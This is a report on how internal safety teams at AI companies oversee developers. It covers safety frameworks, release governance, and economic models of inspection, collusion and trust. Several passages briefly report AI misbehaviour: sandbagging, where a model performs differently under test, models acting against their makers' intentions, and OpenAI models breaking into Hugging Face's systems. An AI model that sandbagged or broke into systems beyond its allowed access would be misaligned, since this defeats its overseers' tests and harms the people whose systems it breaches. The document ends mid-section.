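# How internal safety teams oversee AI developers: monitoring and trust

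## Who oversees whom inside an AI company

Companies that build advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, employ safety staff to assess, reduce or report the risks of the systems that their colleagues build. Those colleagues, the developers, range from the engineers who train a model to the managers who decide when to release it. Safety staff and developers often work on the same model, and safety staff sometimes have to tell a developer that a release must wait.

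Most of what the companies have promised about this arrangement is in documents called safety frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines them as risk management policies meant to keep the dangers of the most capable AI systems to an acceptable level, and adds that each company decides for itself what is acceptable. Two of the rubric's seven grading criteria concern the inside of the company: how likely it is to comply with its own commitments, and whether the people who carry out the framework have the power to do so. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a later survey by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea, lists twelve companies.

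### The chain of parties

The board of directors oversees the executives and can replace them. The executives decide what to build and release. Developers and safety staff both work under the executives as peers, so a safety employee who objects to a release usually has no authority over the person releasing it. AI systems are at the bottom of the hierarchy, and some now do developers' work and need to be overseen too.

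OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives final decisions to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive names. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, reads the test results for each new model and makes a recommendation, which leadership can reject. A committee of the board can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

The chain of oversight is less clear at other companies. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compares eight companies. Under a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made release decisions and then took them to the board. Meta's framework gives the decision to "a leadership team" without naming its members. The institute could not identify an oversight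 body in xAI's framework, and it found no public framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

Economists describe each link in such a chain as a relation between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. (This differs from an "AI agent", which is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools.) Problems arise when the agent wants something different from the principal and also knows more. For example, a homeowner cannot see what a builder has done behind the plaster, and the builder would like to finish early. Most people inside an AI company are both principals and agents. Executives, for instance, answer to the board and delegate to everyone below them. Safety staff are unusual because executives delegate to them the task of watching other agents. This raises the question of what gives safety staff a reason to watch well, which economists have studied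 with formal models.

Oversight is hard because knowledge is spread unevenly along the chain. Developers know which version of the model they tested, which runs failed and what they left out. Safety staff know what the tests are for, since they work out how a model could cause harm, and they can compare projects. Executives know about launch dates, investors and competitors. Directors have the least first-hand knowledge. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, points out that non-executive directors work part-time and depend heavily on what executives tell them.

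Some things about AI systems stay unknown until someone checks. OpenAI's framework accounts for the possibility of "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently under test than in real use. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, that it now monitors every internal use of its frontier models that involves tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

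### What "safety team" covers

The phrase "safety team" covers jobs that have little in common. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, mentions four separate posts, which are head of safety systems, head of preparedness, chief information security officer and chief compliance officer. The main kinds of safety work differ most in what the people doing them can stop.

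| Work | What the staff do | Power to stop a project |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Study how to make AI systems behave as their makers intend | None over other people's projects |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Measure whether a model could help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon | Indirect: a high enough result obliges the company to add safeguards |
| Review before release | Read the test results, judge the safeguards, recommend | Advisory at OpenAI |
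| Policy compliance | Check whether the company keeps to its policy and the law | Can report a breach; executives usually decide what follows |
| Audit | Assess independently whether all of the above works, and report to the board | None directly; the board can act on the report |

Review before release looks like the strongest of these, but OpenAI's leadership chooses the reviewers and can overrule them. It appoints the Safety Advisory Group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms that leadership may renew. The group can find the safeguards sufficient or insufficient, or ask for more evidence, and it commits to keeping its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Leadership can also decide without the group, which in the framework's words cannot "filibuster". However, OpenAI promises to document its reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary, so they could learn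 that an executive had overruled the group.

Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. They define control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", a definition they take from the management literature. Oversight is watching, detecting and reviewing, and it can prevent harm only if somebody with control acts on it. They wrote about the supervision of AI systems, but the distinction fits people just as well, since most safety staff have oversight and the executives have control.

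A written rule can narrow that gap. OpenAI's 2025 framework committed the company to halt further development of any model that reached its "Critical" level of risk until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and it disclosed a two-week pause. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never paused any part of its development over safety before. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that until training runs met the new requirements "people are unable to proceed with their workloads", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. That is full control, but it came from an executive whose title covers both research and safety, not from a reviewer independent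 of the developers. By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from one stage of development to the next, with determinations that "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open how often the group sees them.

### The three lines model

Banks and many other firms divide responsibility for managing risk using the three lines model, which Schuett has applied to AI companies. The first line is the people who run an activity and manage its risks. In an AI laboratory, these are the research leads and product managers. The second line is specialists who advise the first line and monitor and challenge how it handles risk. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management, checks the work of the other two lines and reports to the board.

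Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assign "ownership" of serious risks, "support and monitoring", "assurance" and "oversight". These four responsibilities correspond roughly to the three lines and the board above them.

Safety teams don't fit the scheme well. An alignment researcher who helps train a model for release is doing first-line work, whatever the team is called. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Chinese developer Z.ai counts its post-training team among its safety teams, and post-training is when developers shape how a model behaves. Schuett observed in 2022 that technical safety, ethics and policy teams rarely see risk management as their job, and he advised companies against making them the second line. He also found no sign that the smaller research laboratories had a third line.

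Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines of defence model reduces risk, although three quarters of the internal auditors who answered a worldwide survey in 2015 said their organisation followed it. Critics say that second-line staff are too close to the people who earn the profits and come to share their appetite for risk. They also say that second-line staff may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

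### A skipped test

Suppose that a developer is behind on an updated model due out on Friday. Under OpenAI's framework, every model within its scope goes through a set of automated tests before release, and the results go to the Safety Advisory Group. The developer could run the full set and miss the date, run half of it, or decide that the update is too minor to need testing. OpenAI ordinarily exempts models derived from one that it has already judged to be below the threshold, unless there is reason to expect a significant jump in capability. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model falls within scope in doubtful cases, but only if it hears about them. Where safety staff run the tests themselves, the developer can get much the same result by handing the model over late. Safety staff may or may not learn of any of this.

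A developer who shortens a test to save two days leaves a gap in the record and also biases the result towards release, perhaps without meaning to. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and methods might reveal more. Fewer attempts tend to lower the score further, which makes the model more likely to stay below the level at which the company must apply safeguards.

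Monitoring means checking what developers do against rules or commitments, with consequences for breaches. In the example, the safety colleague pulls the test logs without waiting to hear from the developer, compares them with what the policy requires, and has the release delayed if the tests fall short. A trust-based relationship relies on goodwill and on developers volunteering information, with little checking. In this case, the developer comes to her on Wednesday and admits that the tests will not be finished, and they work out which ones matter most for this model.

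The strongest argument for monitoring is that it does not depend on anyone's good character. Honest people also face deadline pressure, and a developer who believes an update is harmless is the least likely to mention that tests are missing. Logs show the missing tests regardless of what the developer believes. Checking everyone also means that safety staff do not have to accuse anyone, and it leaves evidence that a director or regulator can examine later without having known the people involved.

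Checking needs a rule that both sides read the same way. In February 2026, outside experts claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required against a model acting contrary to its makers' intentions, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (2026). OpenAI answered that the safeguards were required only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, and that the model had not shown this ability. The framework's text partly supports each side. In its table, the phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the column that describes the risk, but the safeguards column calls for protection in large-scale internal use without that condition.

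The best argument for trust is that it leads developers to share concerns that no checklist covers. A developer may have noticed that the model behaved oddly in one training run, or that a test no longer measures what it once did, but his unease won't appear in the logs. This matters most where tests are immature. OpenAI keeps a separate list of "Research Categories", including sandbagging, for dangers that do not yet meet its criteria for regular tracking, and compliance checks have little to check against in these areas. People volunteer their concerns when they expect a fair hearing. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic offered anonymous channels for reporting breaches of its policy and barred retaliation, and found no mention of either protection in the frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta.

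In practice, companies mix monitoring and trust. OpenAI invites any employee to raise concerns about breaches of its framework. This relies on people volunteering information, but OpenAI also promises to investigate and correct what they report, which is monitoring. Under either arrangement, a safety team member has her own interests. She may need the developer's help next month, and her prospects may depend on executives who want the release to go ahead. If she learns that tests are missing and keeps quiet in return for the developer's goodwill, economists would call it collusion, and both monitoring and trust will have failed.

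### What outsiders can see

Public evidence about oversight inside AI companies comes mostly from company documents, leaks and departing staff. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, acknowledge a "significant information gap" about internal deployment, which is a company's use of its own AI systems for its own work.

Documents record what a company has promised, and they go out of date quickly. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. If a document doesn't mention a practice, that is also weak evidence that the company lacks it. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of audit in Meta's framework, yet Schuett had noted that the big technology companies all seem to have internal audit departments, though these often neglect the wider dangers of AI.

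Leaks reveal more about what happens inside a company but are hard to confirm. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the group that assesses catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). People who leave in protest have first-hand knowledge, but they are not a representative sample of those who worked there. As a result, the record probably overrepresents failures. When a developer admits a lapse and the tests get done, people outside the company are unlikely to hear about it.

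## Economic models of monitoring and of the overseer's incentives

Outsiders see little of how safety staff and developers treat each other, but they can use formal economic models to work out what each side has reason to do. Economists assign payoffs to each party's choices and look for combinations that nobody would want to change. The main models of oversight date from the 1980s and 1990s and use examples from factories, public agencies and defence contractors. They apply fairly directly to a developer tempted to skip tests to make a Friday release and a safety colleague who could check the developer's logs.

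### The inspection game

The simplest model has two players, a developer who either runs the test or skips it and an overseer who either inspects the logs or doesn't. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice. Skipping the test saves the developer time worth b. If he skips it and the overseer inspects, she finds the gap, and he has to run the test after all and receives a penalty f, such as a bad mark at his next review. Inspecting takes the overseer time worth c, and she gains g for each skipped test she finds. The table uses b = 2, f = 8, c = 1 and g = 10, in arbitrary units.

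| | Overseer inspects | Overseer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer skips the test | Developer −8, overseer +9 | Developer +2, overseer 0 |
| Developer runs the test | Developer 0, overseer −1 | Developer 0, overseer 0 |

If the overseer always inspects, the developer always runs the test, so inspecting wastes her time. If she stops inspecting, he starts skipping the test, and she has reason to inspect again. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between their two options.

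Suppose the overseer inspects with probability q. A developer who skips the test gains b with probability 1 − q and loses f with probability q, so his average gain is (1 − q)b − qf. Running the test gives him zero. He is indifferent when q = b/(b + f), which is 2/10, or 20%. He would always skip if she inspected less often than that, and never skip if she inspected more often. Now suppose the developer skips with probability s. The overseer gains sg − c on average if she inspects and zero if she doesn't, so she is indifferent when s = c/g, which is 1/10, or 10%.

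Oddly, each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. How often the developer skips depends on the overseer's c and g. Cutting her reward for a catch from 10 to 5 doubles skipping from 10% to 20%. Raising the developer's penalty from 8 to 18 leaves skipping at 10% and only lowers inspection, from 20% to 10%. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) credits the game to Tsebelis, who used it to criticise analyses that treat the chance of getting caught as fixed, even though inspectors respond to how much crime there is.

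This suggests that an AI company may achieve less by penalizing developers more harshly than by giving its safety staff better incentives. A company that threatens to dismiss anyone who skips a test, but gives its safety staff no credit for finding skipped tests, has raised the penalty f and left the overseer's reward g near zero. If g is smaller than c, the overseer never inspects, so the developer always skips the test, however large the penalty.

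These results depend on several assumptions. The first is that a developer caught by the overseer loses the time he saved and also receives the penalty. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) likewise replaces the gain with the penalty. Ishikawa and Fontanari let the offender keep the gain but subtract a larger penalty, which gives the same answer if their penalty equals b + f.

The game also assumes that an inspection always finds the gap. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) allows inspections to fail some of the time. If an inspection catches only half of all skipped tests, the example's inspection rate rises to 40% and its skipping rate to 20%. If it catches fewer than one in five, the developer gains by skipping even when the overseer inspects every time. An overseer can reliably tell from logs that a test never ran, but is much less likely to be able to tell that a developer ran it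 with too few attempts or with weak tools. The model therefore suggests that inspections will deter missing tests better than poor ones.

The overseer in the game cares only about catching skipped tests. Suppose she also loses h whenever a skipped test gets past her, because she would share the blame or worries about what the model might do. The rate of skipping then falls to c/(g + h), which is 5% if h is 10. Automatic checks also reduce skipping. If software cuts the effort of an inspection, c, from 1 to 0.1, the rate falls to 1% even without h.

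The odd result arises mostly because the model assumes that the overseer cannot commit in advance to a rate of inspection. If the company announced that it would pull the logs of one release in four, and developers believed it, they would lose 0.5 on average by skipping and would stop. Penalties would then be useful, since a larger penalty f would let the company deter skipping with fewer checks. But the promise is hard to keep, because once everyone complies, the inspections find nothing and cutting the inspection staff looks like an easy way to save money.

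To examine the paradox, Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles around the mixed equilibrium. In finite populations, chance eventually pushes everyone into the same behaviour, and heavy penalties make it much more likely that crime dies out. Penalties barely above the gain from crime also suppress it, while moderate penalties are the least effective. When inspectors are very scarce, the penalty has no effect and the result depends on how common crime was at the start. Surprisingly, crime then takes over if it starts out rare.

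In these simulations, a behaviour that disappears from the group never returns, so everyone was bound to end up behaving the same way. A real company keeps hiring people with different habits. The simulations are a good reason to doubt that penalties are useless, but they are little help in deciding how large a penalty an AI company should set.

### Collusion between overseer and developer

The inspection game assumes that an overseer who finds a skipped test will report it. Tirole (1986), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, dropped that assumption. His model adds a supervisor, whom the principal hires to watch the agent. In the skipped-test example, the executives are the principal, the developer is the agent, and the safety colleague is the supervisor.

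In a working paper that preceded the article, Tirole (1985) gives the example of a production engineer who samples a worker's output for faulty pieces. The employer sees only that the pieces arrive and relies on the engineer to report their quality. If the worker has nothing to offer the engineer, the employer can pay her a fixed wage and she has no reason to lie. But the two may exchange benefits out of the employer's sight, which Tirole calls "hidden transfers". An engineer on a fixed wage then does better by understating the faults in return for a benefit from the worker. In the extreme case, where the employer has no other evidence of quality, the engineer's reports are worthless and the employer has no reason to hire her.

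In a simplified version of the model, a developer stands to lose r if his colleague reports him, so he would give up to r to keep her quiet. He pays her in favours, which transfer value less efficiently than cash, so she receives only a share k of what he gives up. She can therefore gain up to k times r by staying silent, and the company must make honest reporting worth at least that much to her.

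In the running example, the developer is at +2 if his skipped test goes unreported and at −8 if his colleague reports him, so r is 10. If half the value of a favour reaches the overseer (k = 0.5), the reward for reporting must be at least 5, and the 10 she gets for a catch is enough. If the penalty rises to 18, r becomes 20. A reward of 10 is then only just enough at k = 0.5, and at k = 0.6 she does better by keeping quiet. When collusion is possible, a heavier penalty can therefore stop an honest overseer from reporting unless her reward rises with it, whereas in the inspection game it was harmless at worst.

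Paying overseers for bad news makes their income uncertain, because an overseer whose developers are careful will have little to report and will earn less through no fault of her own. Overseers who dislike that uncertainty will want higher pay on average. Tirole found an exception when the supervisor doesn't mind risk and the outcome can be fully measured in money. The principal can then make her pay depend on the whole outcome, so she no longer gains by hiding anything. This would be hard to arrange for AI safety, where the worst outcomes are rare and may come years after release.

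Rewards can also tempt overseers to make things up. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2006) found that rewards meant to stop supervisors from taking bribes give them a reason to extort innocent people by threatening to report them. In their model, a company may do best to tolerate some bribery but should never tolerate extortion, because extortion punishes good behaviour. They conclude that fighting corruption should start with making information hard to forge. A large reward for the opinion that a developer's tests were "inadequate" would be risky, because such an opinion is much easier to make up than a log with a missing entry.

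**What counts as a favour.** Cash bribes are easy to prove, so Tirole expected most hidden transfers to take other forms. He drew on the French sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a public accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly, which found that foremen mostly sided with their workers and passed little information upwards. In return, the foremen had a calmer workshop, and workers blamed higher management when things went wrong. Tirole also mentions defence contractors who give jobs to officials they have dealt with, and the "mutual affection and respect" that grows between people who work together. He calls much of his evidence casual, and it shows that such exchanges happen but not how common they are.

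At an AI company, a developer could offer a safety colleague early access to a new model, scarce computing time, help from his engineers with her own research, or co-authorship of a paper. He could also praise her to the executives as someone who understands the product. These favours are plausible but not documented, and many are hard to forbid because they are also part of normal cooperation. Tirole noted that a principal may see the transfer and still be unable to prove anything, since a contractor who hires an official can always say he did so for the official's talent.

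Some of these favours require almost nothing of the developer. He can recommend a safety employee for promotion in a minute, and the recommendation may be worth a great deal to her. In that case k is above 1, and the reward for reporting would have to exceed everything the developer stands to lose. A safety employee who owns shares in the company has the same reason to keep quiet even if nobody does her a favour, because a successful release makes her richer.

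Collusion can also happen before the supervisor has found anything. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cases in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. In the example, the developer asks his colleague not to pull the logs this week because the team is under pressure, and she agrees, so she has no findings to conceal. Bac and Kucuksenel found that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion when supervision is cheap and likely to turn something up, which is another argument for automatic logging.

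Tirole thought the safety employee's relationship with the developer was usually stronger than her long relationship with the executives, which might otherwise keep her loyal to them. The developer knows whether he skipped the test, so he can tell at once whether she kept her side of a bargain, while the executives cannot tell whether her clean report was honest. Senior people also change jobs more often, so she and the developer know each other for longer.

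Tirole added that the upper levels can collude too. Safety staff who depend on the executives for promotion could help them hide a problem from the board. Rewarding safety staff for reporting to the executives would not reduce this risk.

Tirole's remedies mostly keep people from getting to know each other too well. Organisations can rotate supervisors, hire outside auditors and consultants, or replace discretion with impersonal rules that leave the supervisor nothing to trade. He saw the anonymous review of journal articles as another example, since the referee and the author deal with each other only once. All of these remedies lose information. Tirole observed that consultants are expensive and often see less of what goes on. A safety employee who moves to a new product team every six months will owe few favours, but she will also spend much of her time learning what her predecessor already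 knew.

Long relationships may have some value even when they involve kickbacks. *Relational incentive contracts with collusion* (Troya-Martinez and Wren-Lewis, 2017) models a supervisor who cares about both production and kickbacks and who manages workers through informal promises. A firm that promises a reward for good work is tempted to break its promise once the work is done, and a supervisor with her own stake in the relationship may be more likely to keep it. The principal does best with a supervisor whose interests only partly match its own. The model concerns production, not safety, but a similar problem arises when a company promises fair treatment to developers who admit mistakes. A safety colleague who will keep working with those developers has more reason to honour that promise than an auditor who is about to leave.

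### Why interference can reduce initiative

So far the overseer has only had to find out whether the developer did something they both knew he should do. In much of the work on new AI systems, nobody knows in advance which test is the right one. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, studied decisions of this kind. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows nothing about the options has formal authority but will usually approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, which gives the subordinate real authority.

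In their model, a principal and an agent can each put effort into learning about a set of possible projects. The agent prefers one project and the principal may prefer another. If the principal learns enough, she picks her own favourite and overrules him. If she doesn't but he does, she approves his proposal. If neither learns anything, they do nothing.

Suppose that the project is a plan for testing an unfamiliar model. Let v be the developer's gain from having his own plan adopted, e the probability that he comes up with a good plan, and m the probability that the principal, who has authority over him, learns enough to choose for herself. His effort benefits him only when she hasn't learned enough, so his expected gain is e(1 − m)v. If the effort reduces that gain by e²/2, he will choose e = (1 − m)v. When v is 0.8 and the principal never intervenes, e is 80%. If she chooses for herself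 half the time, e falls to 40%. His lower effort gives her more reason to investigate, which discourages him further.

Developers may also hold back what they already know. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent can give the principal information that makes it easier for her to investigate. He does so only if he expects to do better when she decides than when he tries to get his own way. If her choice would give him 30% of what he would gain from his own plan, and he has a 40% chance of finding that plan if she stays uninformed, he will keep quiet. If her choice would give him 60%, he will tell her. A developer who has seen a model behave strangely faces a similar decision, which depends largely on whether he expects safety staff to use the information reasonably.

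However, Aghion and Tirole point out that their result covers only decisions where the right action is unknown. Where both sides know in advance what would be wrong, as when a manager embezzles or a taxpayer cheats, more checking makes the agent behave better. Skipping a required test belongs with these cases. An overseer who checks the logs to see whether a test ran does not discourage anyone from inventing a better one, though she might if she also insisted on choosing every test herself. The model leaves out resentment, so experiments are needed to find out whether people resent even having their logs checked.

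The distinction between formal and real authority also helps to explain who decides on a release. At OpenAI, the leadership has formal authority, but if the leaders have no time to read the test results, the Safety Advisory Group may have real authority, because they will tend to follow its advice. Aghion and Tirole found that overwork and urgency both shift real authority downwards. Their example is the outside members of a thesis jury, who must accept the thesis if they wait for the finished document before getting involved. A developer who hands over his model on Thursday evening puts his safety colleague in the same position, because she can still object but has no time to find a reason.

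Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement between full control and full delegation, in which the agent goes ahead without approval and the principal can stop the project later at some cost. The principal then steps in only when a lot is at stake, and the agent keeps most of his initiative. This could suit an internal experiment that a company can switch off, but it is a poor fit for publishing a model's weights, which the company cannot take back.

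### Measured duties and unmeasured ones

The inspection game and Tirole's model both imply that the overseer should be rewarded for what she finds and reports. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave a reason for caution in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Most jobs consist of several tasks, some much easier to measure than others. Their best-known example is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

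Suppose a safety employee spends 20 hours a week checking that developers have completed the required tests and another 20 looking for dangers that no test covers. She likes the work enough to put in 40 hours on a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides them. The company can count completed checks, but it cannot tell how well she looks for other dangers. If it pays even a small bonus for each completed check, she will spend all 40 hours on checks, because each hour she moves to them earns her more money. In this simplified case, a company that needs both tasks done does best with a fixed salary and no bonus.

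In real work, an extra hour on one task often displaces less than an hour of another, and Holmström and Milgrom worked out how this changes the best bonus. Let B₁ be the value to the company of another hour on the measured task, B₂ the value of another hour on the unmeasured task, and d the hours of unmeasured work that each additional measured hour displaces. A bonus is worth paying only if B₁ is greater than d times B₂. Suppose another hour of checks, which are measured, is worth 3, and another hour of open-ended work, which is not, is worth 5. If each additional hour of checks displaces half an hour of open-ended work, the company gains 3 and loses 2.5, so it should pay a small bonus. If it displaces 0.8 of an hour, the company loses 4 and the bonus does harm.

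Each kind of work can also make the other easier, which makes d negative and strengthens the case for a bonus. For example, an overseer who reads logs all day may be the first to notice that a model is behaving strangely. Incentives for compliance checks can therefore be good or bad for safety, depending on whether the checks teach the overseer something or only take up her time, which probably differs between companies.

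The same problem affects developers. If their managers count completed tests, developers will focus on completing them, possibly with fewer attempts on each, and will have less time to investigate odd results that no checklist covers. More monitoring can therefore produce a fuller record but less knowledge of the model, even if everyone acts in good faith.

Holmström and Milgrom's solution is to give the easily measured tasks to some people, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks to others, with fixed pay. At an AI developer, one team would check compliance while another did open-ended research on the model's dangers. The drawback is that the researchers would no longer see the logs, and the compliance team may not understand what it finds in them.

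### Trust as reduced monitoring

The models so far treat trust as what remains when nobody checks. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines it more precisely, as checking on someone less often after they have behaved well for a while. An outsider can therefore observe trust without knowing what the person who trusts feels.

In one simulation, players meet in pairs for many rounds and can either cooperate or defect in each. Checking what the other player did lowers a player's payoff. Players imitate those with higher payoffs, so successful strategies spread. Some players always cooperate and some always defect. Others play tit-for-tat, which means they cooperate in the first round and then copy their partner's last move, and they check every round.

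Two further strategies involve trust. A "trust-based cooperator" begins with tit-for-tat. Once her partner has cooperated a set number of times more than he has defected (three in most of the simulations), she cooperates automatically and checks his moves with a probability of usually 25% per round. If she finds a defection, she returns to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game. A "trust-based defector" cooperates until his partner stops checking regularly, then defects every time. In the example, he is a developer who runs every test on his first three releases because he expects nobody to check the fourth.

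The trusting strategy did well even with such exploiters around. It helped cooperation most in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does. In a population without it, constant checking lowers tit-for-tat's payoff until that strategy dies out, and cooperation disappears too. Trust made less difference in the stag hunt, where each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. There, unconditional cooperators could do well without checking anyone.

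Perret and colleagues found a stronger case for trust when players sometimes did the opposite of what they intended. Two tit-for-tat players can fall into a long series of retaliations after a single slip. A trust-based cooperator often doesn't notice the slip because she isn't checking, so cooperation continues. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust helped most when players made mistakes in about 2–3% of rounds. When players made mistakes, trust also raised cooperation in the stag hunt. A safety team that treats every incomplete log as misconduct could start a similar cycle of retaliation with developers who simply made an error.

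How rarely the trusting player should check depends on the game. Lowering the probability of a check from 25% to 4% increased cooperation in the stag hunt and reduced it in the prisoner's dilemma. In a game of 50 rounds, the formulas in the paper imply that an exploiter gets away with about four defections before a check at 25%, and about 21 at 4%. Likewise, in the inspection game, a developer who expects a check on one release in four loses 0.5 on average by skipping a test, while one who expects a check on one in 25 gains 1.6. With those payoffs, a developer loses on average by skipping a test as long as the probability of a check is above 20%.

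A company therefore needs to know its developers' incentives. Frequent checks waste time if developers mostly want a safe release and will do their part when others do theirs. But if missing a deadline would hurt them badly, their situation is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, where each is tempted not to do their part, and the checks should continue.

The exact figures may not be reliable guides to real safety teams. Perret and colleagues set the number of good moves needed for trust, and the rate of later checks, by hand instead of letting them evolve. In the model, a player who loses trust never regains it, although real coworkers often make up. The two players are also equals with the same choices, whereas a safety employee and a developer have different jobs and different things to lose.

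### A close overseer and a distant one

Tirole's remedies favour an overseer who keeps her distance from developers, while Aghion and Tirole's model gives reasons to want one whom developers will talk to. A small calculation, made for this report with invented percentages, shows why the choice matters.

Suppose a year's releases contain 100 safety problems. A distant overseer, who reads documents and rarely meets the developers, finds 20 of them and reports 95% of what she finds. A close overseer works alongside the developers and finds 60, but friendship and favours lead her to report only 70% of those. A captured overseer is equally close but has largely taken the developers' side, and reports 30% of what she finds.

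| Overseer | Problems found | Share reported | Problems reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant | 20 | 95% | 19 |
| Close | 60 | 70% | 42 |
| Close and captured | 60 | 30% | 18 |

The close overseer reports more than twice as many problems as the distant one, even though she doesn't report 18 that she knows of. She remains the better choice unless she reports less than about 32% of what she finds. On these figures, a company should prefer a close overseer even if capture is quite likely, because a captured overseer does almost as well as a distant one. But if a captured overseer reported only 10% of what she found, the company should choose a distant overseer whenever the chance of capture was above roughly 64%.

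Counting the problems reported also overstates how well the close overseer does, because it gives every problem equal weight. The developer would lose most from a report that stops a release, so by Tirole's reasoning the developer will offer the most to suppress it. An overseer who reports 42 minor faults but withholds a serious one has done worse than the table suggests.

A company could employ both overseers. If they found and reported problems independently of each other, together they would report about 53 of the 100, or 34 if the close overseer had been captured. In practice the totals would probably be lower, because the same problems are easiest for everyone to find and the two overseers' reports would overlap more.

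Executives would have trouble telling from the reports alone whether their overseer was distant or captured, because the distant overseer reports 19 problems and the captured one reports 18. To tell, they would need to know what the overseer had found but not reported, for instance from records of her test runs that someone else can read.

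## Does being checked reduce goodwill? Experiments and a study of mines

Aghion and Tirole's explanation of why interference reduces initiative leaves out resentment. A developer who takes a check as a sign of distrust may do less of what he used to do willingly, even if the check doesn't burden him. Economists call this loss of voluntary effort crowding out, and it can happen when an employer controls or pays for work that people already did of their own accord.

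If checking strongly crowds out goodwill, developers may stop volunteering concerns once a safety team starts reading logs, but if the effect is weak, the team can read logs and still hear those concerns. The evidence comes from laboratory games, a call centre and a group of Australian mines.

### The hidden costs of control

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld ran the best-known experiment and published it in 2006 as *The Hidden Costs of Control*. They paired participants anonymously, one as principal and the other as agent. The agent started with 120 points, worth real money, and the principal with none. The agent decided how many points to give up, and the principal received two for each. An agent who cared only about money would have kept all 120.

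Before the agent chose how much to give, the principal decided whether to leave him free to give anything from 0 to 120 points or to impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20, depending on the treatment. Agents stated what they would give in each case before they learned what the principal had decided. This let Falk and Kosfeld compare how the same person responded to control and to trust.

| Minimum the principal could impose | Average transfer with control | Average transfer without control | Principals who chose control |
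|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 | 26% |
| 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 | 29% |
| 20 | 25.4 | 26.7 | 48% |

Principals who imposed a minimum of 5 received about half as much as they would have by leaving the agent alone. The loss was smaller with a minimum of 10 and nearly disappeared at 20. A low minimum gets little from agents who would have given nothing, and it still offends the others. A higher minimum gets enough from the selfish agents to make up for most of the lost generosity.

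Falk and Kosfeld asked agents how they felt about control. Most of those who had reacted badly described it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose. In a further treatment, the rules set a minimum of 10 instead of leaving the choice to the principal. These agents gave more than agents whose principal had chosen the same minimum, so agents seem to have minded the principal's decision to impose a limit more than the limit itself.

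An AI company could apply that last result by pulling the logs of every release, or of releases picked at random. A developer would then have no reason to think that his safety colleague distrusts him in particular, whereas he would have one if she asked for his logs the day after an argument.

The comparison is loose, though, because what Falk and Kosfeld call control is a minimum set on the agent's choice, with no inspection. The nearest equivalent at an AI company would be software that blocks a model's release until the required tests have run. A reviewer who reads the logs afterwards leaves the developer free to skip a test and face the consequences. Developers might resent this review less, because they still have a choice, or more, because another person is checking their work.

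The players were also strangers who met once, and the agent's transfer was a pure gift. By contrast, a developer who tests a model carefully helps the safety team but also protects the public and his own reputation. Professional pride might keep him testing properly even when he is annoyed, but it might also make the distrust more insulting.

Averages also matter less in AI safety than in the game. In the game, ten agents who each give 10 points more can make up for one who gives 100 less. At an AI company, most missing tests would have found nothing, but one might have shown that a model could help with an attack. This is a reason to set a firm minimum for the most important tests, even if doing so reduces goodwill somewhat. But a warning that an irritated developer keeps to himself could matter just as much, and a minimum can't force him to give it.

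### When the effect shrinks

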